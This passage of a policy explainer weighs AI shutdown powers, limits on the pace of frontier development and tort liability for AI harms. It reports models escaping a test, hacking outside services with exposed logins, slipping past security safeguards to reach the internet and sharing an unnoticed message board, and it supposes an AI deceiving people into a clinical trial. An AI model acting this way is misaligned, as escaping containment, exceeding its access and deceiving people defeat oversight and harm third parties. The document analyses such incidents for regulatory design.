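The House bills also apply to different companies. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover all three invented companies, because it depends only on training compute. The Kill Switch Act covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. That excludes Birch and Cedar, although their models are as capable as Alder's.

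### Would these powers have reached a model that escaped during testing?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill the same week news broke that OpenAI models had escaped from a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Rep. Ted Lieu's office says in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that the models roamed the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four services.

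Yet the Kill Switch Act might not have covered this incident. The Secretary can issue an order only after a "covered incident", and the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a model to find its faults. OpenAI could argue that the whole incident was part of a test. The government could reply that the test ended when the models reached someone else's computers, since the bill says red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing".

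The bill also defines loss of control partly by whether a model pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. If the models broke out to finish the task their testers had set, arguably only their method was unintended. The sponsors could solve both problems by saying that the exemption ends as soon as a model reaches any outside system without permission.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power expressly covers development and internal use, with no exemption for tests. The danger threshold would be harder to meet, because the Secretary would have to determine, at least provisionally, that the models risked a single incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Hacking several services falls far short of that, but the threshold applies to what could happen next. An official could reasonably have worried that uncontrolled models would break into one company after another.

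An order could also have come late. Even if OpenAI had noticed the escape immediately, the bill's 72-hour deadline would have let the company report it as late as the end of the third day of a four-day incident. An order would have helped only if OpenAI had been unable or unwilling to stop the models itself.

The Senate draft's blocking power apparently applies to releases. As reported, it would not have stopped the escape, but it could have kept the same models off the market afterwards.

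### Is a model a form of speech?

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence to release one may be a prior restraint.

The closest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a federal trial court accepted that software could be speech. Mark and Scher note that the appeals court did not extend this reasoning to object code, the version of a program meant for machines, and that the Supreme Court never heard the case. They think the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which are only numbers that a computer uses.

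Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI models. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's outputs are hard to see as messages from one human to another, because a chatbot can express opinions that everyone at its developer rejects. Another Lawfare essay says language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", so the government would have to meet the strictest constitutional test. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing law either way.

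In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a ban, and prove that the ban is justified. The FRONTIER Act would do badly by that standard. It allows 45 days without ordinary court review, and after that the company, not the government, has to bring the case. Its exception for constitutional claims mentions challenges to the law itself and to the Secretary's authority, so a developer that accepted the law but believed a particular order punished it for its political views might not qualify.

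The purpose of a rule matters too. Restricting a model because it can break into hospital computers regulates what the model does, but withholding approval until a chatbot changes its answers about the president is censorship. A statute should bar officials from considering the viewpoints a model expresses and require them to name the dangerous ability that justifies a restriction.

### Staff, delay and favouritism

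Licensing would work only if the regulator could recognise a dangerous model. Mark and Scher support licensing but worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. They also expect courts to require a new act of Congress before any agency can license models.

A regulator could find enough staff to review frontier models because there are few of them. If developers submitted 20 models a year and ten specialists spent six weeks on each, the reviews would take 1,200 specialist-weeks, or about 26 people working full time. Britain's institute already employs far more than that. If the law covered 200 models, the regulator would need about 260 specialists and would probably start relying on checklists. An emergency power requires fewer reviews, but the regulator's staff must be ready to judge an unfamiliar danger within hours.

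A common objection is that delays would help China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the June restrictions threaten to slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory. Delay also hurts people who would use a new model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

How much of its lead a developer loses depends on what it may do while it waits. If it can keep using the model for research, a 30-day review makes each release 30 days later, but the delays don't add up, because work on the next model continues in the meantime. If the government also suspends development, every pause sets back all the later models. A review limited to release, with a fixed 30-day deadline, should therefore shorten an American company's lead over foreign rivals by about a month. An open-ended review could shorten it by much more.

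The regulator's choices could also distort markets. If one bank is among the 20 organisations with early access to a model and its competitor is not, an official's decision has let the first bank secure its systems and build new services weeks earlier. Officials could also use approvals to reward political allies. The FRONTIER Act does not rule out lists of approved organisations, because an order may restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons". Congress should require the government to base access on published criteria, such as running a hospital or a power grid, and let anyone who meets them apply.

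### Weights that nobody can recall

A shutdown power works only if somebody controls the model. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because customers used it through Anthropic's service. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control once it publishes the weights. A developer also loses control if someone steals the weights, or if an escaped model copies itself to other computers.

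A common objection to kill switches is that they assume a central point of control that doesn't exist. A contributor to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* makes this argument and would prefer real-time independent audits with strong enforcement. The objection is right about models with published weights but overstated for the leading American models, which mostly run on computers their developers own or rent.

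The bills handle published weights badly. A FRONTIER Act order would apply to modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded a copy could keep running it. The Kill Switch Act would require every covered company to be able to shut its models down, which no company can do after publishing the weights. Read literally, it would stop large companies from publishing the weights of any model that cost more than $100 million in computing, however harmless. The Secretary might write an exception, but Congress should make that decision openly.

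A shutdown can also do harm. Hospitals and power companies may come to depend on a model, and an attacker who gained control of the shutdown switch could cut them all off at once. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. The risk is a good reason to require backup systems and to keep the switch in the developer's hands, with the government able only to order its use. But developers already need a way to turn off a faulty model, so the risk is a weak reason to have no switch.

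An emergency power with quick court review is probably enough for models that stay on a developer's computers, since the developer can withdraw them after release. The case for prior approval is much stronger for published weights. A narrow law could require approval only to publish the weights of a model that has shown a specific, severe ability in tests, such as giving a novice usable help with a pathogen. Even this law would be legally risky. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The law also wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights that Americans could download the same day.

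## Should the development of more capable AI be slowed or capped?

Even a perfect system for approving or blocking individual models would leave companies free to start on the next one. Other proposals would slow development itself, so that safety research, security and governments have time to catch up. They range from a voluntary delay by one company to a worldwide ban.

| Proposal | What it limits | How to measure it | Who enforces it |
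|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own delay | Its next training run, or its research use of a new model | Days or weeks | The developer |
| Limits agreed among developers | How capable new models become | Perplexity and other tests | Nobody named so far |
| A legal waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Days since training ended | A government agency |
| A legal cap on computing | The size of training runs, or the computing spent on AI research | Operations or chips | A regulator or treaty body |
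| A ban on superintelligence | AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work | Undecided | Governments |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done on their own

In the summer of 2026, employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking that the world be able to slow AI down if necessary. OpenAI replied that this might be needed "at some point in the future", according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. That September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

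On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In remarks quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

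The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's delay of a training run from November to January would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, attributes the small effect mainly to Anthropic continuing its research during the delay. Its staff can keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly behind the next one. They can also keep improving their training methods, so the January run may start with better methods than the November run would have.

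A six-week wait can delay research by only a few days. For example, if the new model would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), going without it for 42 days loses 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress. Lifland thinks the project's model underestimates the delay slightly. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of better-protected weights, which was one of the main reasons for waiting.

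Anthropic's other step may slow progress more. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human understanding or intervention.

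In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the waiting period would delay superintelligence. Lifland estimated the waiting period's effect on two earlier milestones.

| Wait for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
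|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

A repeated wait delays superintelligence by more than its own length because each model helps build the next. The delays are still far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. Both sets of estimates are uncertain, and they come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland generously assumed the wait would apply to every small improvement, but a company might release a series of minor upgrades and argue that none of them advanced the frontier.

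### Is perplexity a good speed limit?

Hours after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman suggested a measure from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" earlier that month.

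Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers take the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, and average over a large body of text:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = *e*^loss

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when a model's loss, which falls as its predictions improve, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026). A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers would promise not to cross an agreed limit until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

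Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three objections to using it as a limit. His first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures behind this. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that measures overall capability:

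| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also objects that developers could cheat with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the loss gets worse but the model does not. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

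His third objection is that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models misbehave. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

Loss per token also depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models have the same total loss on a passage, but one company divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the second company's loss per token will be a third lower. An outside body could easily fix this by testing every model on the same text and dividing its total loss by the number of characters.

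Larsen and colleagues, writing two days before Kaplan, also saw that a cap could be gamed and would not capture progress after pre-training. They would still welcome one because developers could improve it later. But they also think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a perplexity cap would not prevent the danger it is meant to address. Kaplan's alternative looks better. He would track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with auditors working inside the companies. Developers could try to game these measures too, but gaming all of them at once would be harder.

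None of this works if developers decide for themselves when they have met the conditions. Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, but Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a milestone had been reached. OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the Hugging Face hack, according to *The Pacing of the Frontier*. A company that can miss this should not be the only judge of its own monitoring. (Competition law may also restrict what rivals can agree.)

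### Caps set by law

The simplest legal cap would ban training runs that use more than a set number of operations. A regulator could check the number against the developer's records, chips and electricity use. But a fixed cap becomes less effective as training methods improve. If improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10^25.

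Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap on training compute at that level, which California and New York use for their disclosure rules, would not have stopped them. To stop such models, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, eventually to the amount of compute that small firms use to train theirs.

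Lifland prefers to cap the computing power a company uses for AI research and development. The company could still run its existing models for customers, but it would have less capacity to train new models and run the experiments that lead to better methods. This addresses the cause of the erosion. Compliance is harder to check, though, because an auditor has to distinguish research experiments from ordinary work on the same chips. The company could also switch its chips back to research as soon as the cap ended.

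### Banning superintelligence until it is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The proposed ban has no fixed end date, unlike the six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 that the institute's 2023 open letter requested. No major developer complied with that request.

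Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, debated the statement with Dean Ball on the podcast *Doom Debates* soon afterwards, before Ball joined OpenAI. Tegmark argued that such a ban would only require AI companies, like drug companies, to satisfy independent experts before selling anything. The company would have to show that it could control the system, and regulators would not have to predict everything that could go wrong.

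Ball objected that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to ban it. A broad definition could outlaw systems that cure diseases, and a narrow one would be easy to avoid. He has also asked how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe if nobody was allowed to build it. Somebody would presumably need permission to try, and if a government ran the project, a few officials would control the most powerful technology in the world.

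Ball is right that the statement could not serve as a statute. "Strong public buy-in" might mean an opinion poll, a vote in Congress or a referendum in every country. But legislators often address a vague danger, such as dangerous driving, by limiting something they can measure, such as speed. His point about who gets to experiment is harder to answer. Scientists could learn a lot from weaker models, but they would eventually have to decide whether those results applied to a much stronger one. A ban therefore needs rules for supervised research, and those rules should keep any one company or government from controlling the research.

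### A treaty that counts chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed plans for a global halt. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. Under the agreement, a coalition of countries led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require countries to declare and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing models could stay in use. The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of the American disclosure threshold, so it would rule out new frontier models trained from scratch.

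Verification would start with the chips. Inspectors would monitor the factories that make them and track where they go. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how the owner was using the chips. Large data centres are hard to hide because of the buildings, cooling and power they need.

The exempt clusters are small enough to make large training runs slow. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, sixteen of them do 6.4 × 10^15 and would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Someone could cheat by combining many hidden clusters, but each one would give inspectors and informers another chance to notice.

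Better methods would weaken this protection as well. If they tripled efficiency every year, 16 chips could do the work of 432 after three years. The agreement would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide, and would rely partly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect such research. This ban is the most troubling part of the agreement. Counting chips restricts a few large companies, but policing research could mean watching thousands of scientists, and governments could misuse that power.

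Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for an agreement does not exist. Lifland treats their proposal as one possible basis for a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

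### Asking a court to stop development

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

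California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets judges order companies to stop them. Under one common test of unfairness, the court weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. The executives' warnings matter here because a company would find it awkward to tell a judge that a danger is far-fetched after its chief executive has described it in public.

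The plaintiffs face several obstacles. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, although the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it had to divert staff time to fight the practice. Courts may refuse to decide complex questions of economic policy under this law. A judge who agreed with the plaintiffs would still have to define which models companies must stop developing, without a regulator's staff to help. A complete halt therefore seems unlikely. The suit could still be useful if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand the companies' internal documents about risk.

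### What if rivals don't slow down?

A company that delays alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay would use up most of a two-month lead. Such a delay still makes sense if the company uses the time to protect its weights from theft, because stolen weights could help a rival far more than the delay would. But no company can do this many times without losing its lead. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that a careful company has to lead at all. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and that its racing encourages others to race.

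A law would bind all American companies at once, but not Chinese ones. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The waiting period he proposes would use up about 3.5 to 5 months of that lead by the time AI could do most white-collar work. The United States would still be ahead, though not by much if its lead is only six months. Export controls could lengthen the lead by denying China chips. On Amodei's view, then, a domestic law may be enough. Lifland, however, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, and no lead over China is that long, so on his view an international agreement is essential.

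### Does a pause only store up progress for later?

While a cap is in force, companies may keep buying chips and discovering better methods. Researchers call this unused progress an overhang. If a company's computing doubles every year and a cap holds for two years, the company can train a model with four times the computing it had at the start when the cap ends. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on pre-training would also give companies time to find better ways to train.

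The objection is right that a badly designed pause can make progress more sudden, but a sudden jump later isn't always worse than no pause. Suppose a cap lasts two years and companies then catch up with the old trend in six months. Dangerous models still arrive later, but society has to deal with two and a half years of progress in those six months. The delay is worthwhile only if people use it to improve monitoring and security. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that governments can reduce the jump by lifting limits gradually. They would also restrict the search for better training methods, which is the part most likely to leak.

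### The cost of waiting

Delaying more capable AI also harms people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) gives faster science, new treatments and better cyber defence as reasons to keep building. If delaying a model by a year also delays a cancer drug by a year, some patients the drug would have saved will die.

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose, very unrealistically, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then allow 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8.2 billion). If AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a reduction of more than about 0.01 points would be enough.

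People who think extinction is a real possibility can justify a long delay if it makes the outcome safer, but someone who puts the whole risk at one in a million cannot. A delay that only gives the lead to a more reckless developer increases the risk and loses the benefits too. The benefits lost also depend on which activities stop. During a pause in training new models, hospitals and laboratories could keep finding uses for existing ones, which they have barely begun to do.

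## Who should pay when AI causes harm?

Liability law leaves developers free to decide what to build and when to release it, but makes them pay if those decisions wrongfully injure someone. Most of the rules come from tort law, which lets people sue over an injury even if they had no contract with whoever caused it. American state courts have developed tort law case by case, so it applies to AI without any new statute.

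### One hospital attack, three kinds of claim

Suppose a criminal gets around the safeguards on a model made by Alder, the largest of the three invented companies. He uses it to write software that locks a hospital's computers. The hospital loses $30 million, and a patient dies because the emergency room has to close. The police never find the criminal, so the hospital and the patient's family sue Alder.

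In a negligence claim, the claimants must prove that Alder owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss the law recognises. Duty is the first obstacle, because American courts don't generally require a company to protect people from someone else's crime unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, or its own conduct increased the danger. The family would argue that Alder increased the danger by selling a tool that writes attack software. The hospital faces another obstacle, because many courts don't allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses.

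The plaintiffs must then name a precaution that Alder should have taken, which will be difficult if Alder used the same tests and filters as its competitors.

Causation has two parts. The first is whether the attack would have happened anyway. Alder will say that the criminal could have used an open-weight model or hired a hacker. If experts agree that he had a 70% chance of succeeding without Alder's model, the attack would probably have happened anyway, and the family may lose even though the model made the attack more likely. The second is whether the connection between the model and the harm is close enough, since a deliberate crime by someone else can relieve a company of responsibility unless the crime was foreseeable. Disclosure laws help victims with this second part, because a company that has published a plan for preventing cyberattacks will find it hard to argue that one was unforeseeable.

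In a product liability claim, the plaintiffs must show that the model is a product, that it was defective when Alder supplied it, and that the defect caused the harm. In principle it doesn't matter how careful Alder was. Under one common test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test fits this case poorly because the consumer was the criminal, and the model did what he wanted. Under another test, a product is defective if the risks of its design outweighed the benefits, and many states require the plaintiffs to point to a safer design. In practice this can closely resemble negligence. A filter that would have blocked the criminal's request is good evidence of a safer design, unless it would also have stopped hospital security staff from testing their own systems. Lawyers also dispute whether a model that customers use through a website is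 a product or a service.

The law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. *Restatement*-style definitions of such activities, including the one in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024), require "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. The activity must also be uncommon. Using a chatbot is now very common, but only a few companies train frontier models. If a court treated training these models like blasting, plaintiffs would not have to identify a precaution that the developer missed.

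Plaintiffs would still have to show that the company is liable even though a criminal carried out the attack. The 1978 Alaska case *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* would help them. Thieves had set off explosives in a company's storage site, and the state's supreme court held the company strictly liable for the damage. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow that decision, and an AI model is a less obvious danger than a building full of explosives.

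| Claim | What the victims must prove about Alder | Hardest step, apart from causation |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It owed them a duty and failed to take reasonable care | Naming a reasonable precaution it missed |
| Product liability | Its model was a defective product | Showing a safer design that kept the model useful |
| Strict liability | Its activity was abnormally dangerous | Persuading a court to apply the rule to AI |

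### What the chatbot lawsuits have decided so far

The closest real parallels to the hospital attack are lawsuits over mass shootings. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information he could use to plan the attack. In her complaint, she alleges that the chatbot's unsafe condition was "a substantial factor in causing the harm", according to CyberScoop. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

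OpenAI would find it harder to plead ignorance about the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people and the shooter. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over concerning use, but the shooter opened a second one. Victims and their families say OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

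If that is true, the plaintiffs can cite *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's supreme court held that a therapist may have to take steps to protect a person whom a patient has threatened. But a chatbot company is not a therapist, and a duty to report users would lead to false reports. If a company with a billion users wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would report 10,000 innocent people. It would be much easier to defend a duty that applied only when trained staff had read the conversations and found a serious threat. The California court may never decide this question, because OpenAI argued in September that British Columbia's courts should hear the cases.

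Most of the other suits concern suicide or mental illness. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's claims against Character.AI to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case, along with suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court documents did not disclose the terms and that judges still had to approve them. If the Florida case ends in a settlement, no higher court will review the judge's early ruling.

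The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI for defective design and negligence. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. A California judge has since grouped the case with others against the company. The twelve cases include allegations that the chatbot reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

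These rulings decide whether cases can go ahead, not whether a chatbot was defective or caused a death. The hospital's case would also be weaker than the Raines' in one respect, because the hospital never dealt with Alder. Adam Raine was a customer, and his parents can rely on months of his conversations with the product.

Individual victims can sometimes get help faster than through a damages claim. One woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

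### Weil's case against relying on negligence

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks the negligence standard is too narrow. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the example of a driver who runs someone over with an SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would ask whether Alder ran the usual tests before it released its model, but probably not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understands.

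The usual precautions may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Suppose a standard filter leaves $20 million of expected harm, and Alder could remove $15 million of that with $5 million of new safety research. Under negligence, Alder owes nothing for the remaining harm once it has installed the filter, so it has no financial reason to do the research. Under strict liability, Alder would have to pay for that harm, so spending $5 million on research would cut its expected liability by $15 million. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this incentive a major advantage over detailed regulation too, since regulators are better at enforcing known precautions than at getting companies to discover new ones.

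Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place, and who worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. He answers that strict liability discourages a release only when the risks exceed the benefits. But that is true only if the developer receives most of the benefits. Suppose a model would earn Alder $100 million, save patients and other customers a further $500 million, and cause $200 million of expected harm. Society would gain $400 million, but Alder would lose $100 million after paying for the harm, so it would cancel the release.

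Weil would use grants, tax credits and prizes to reward developers for benefits they can't charge for. Governments rarely aim subsidies that precisely, so strict liability would sometimes hold back a useful model. But many industries create benefits they can't charge for, and the law doesn't excuse them all from compensating the people they injure. The risk of holding back useful models is a better reason to limit strict liability to the most capable models and to physical harm than to abandon it. The rule should also let courts reduce an award if the victim was careless, such as a hospital that ignored warnings to update its software for years.

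### Punitive damages for a disaster that didn't happen

Strict liability has little effect on harm that a company could never pay for. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm, an expected loss of $100 million. A firm worth $20 billion, including its insurance, can pay at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. It will not spend $50 million on a precaution that removes the risk, even though doing so would prevent $100 million in expected harm.

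Weil would make up the difference with punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. A court would award them after a smaller accident that could easily have been a disaster. In the example, $80 million of the expected loss is missing. If the same conduct has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that the firm can pay for, the court can work out the award:

punitive damages = (chance of disaster × harm the firm couldn't pay) ÷ chance of the smaller accident

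= (0.001 × $80 billion) ÷ 0.1 = $800 million

Before it releases the model, the firm now expects to pay $80 million in punitive damages as well as the original $20 million, so the $50 million precaution becomes worth buying.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each victim receives $20 million in punitive damages. But with awards of this size, the developer would expect to pay the full $2 billion only if an accident like this was certain. If the chance of one was 10%, the awards would have to be ten times larger.

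The proposal depends on small accidents being much more common than disasters. With the firm and the disaster in the first example, the required award grows quickly as the smaller accident becomes rarer:

| Chance of the smaller accident | Punitive damages needed | Can the firm pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $800 million | Yes |
| 1% | $8 billion | Yes |
| 0.4% | $20 billion | Only by giving up everything it has |
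| 0.1% | $80 billion | No |

Weil acknowledges that a firm could also try to escape punitive damages by preventing the small accidents without reducing the risk of a disaster. Cutting the chance of a small accident from 10% to 1% wouldn't help the firm, because the award would rise to match. But if it could almost eliminate these accidents for $5 million, it would avoid about $80 million in expected damages, and society would lose its warning of a disaster.

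### What a court would need to know

To set the $800 million figure, a court would need estimates of several things:

- the chance and size of the disaster
- how much the firm could have paid, including its insurance
- the chance of the smaller accident
- how closely the two risks are connected

The connection between the accident and the disaster matters because the award should encourage precautions against the disaster. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, measures this connection by how much precautions against the accident would also reduce the risk of disaster. If halving the expected harm from the accident would also halve the risk of disaster, the two are closely connected. If it would reduce that risk by only 10%, the connection is weak, and his formula gives the victim a smaller award.

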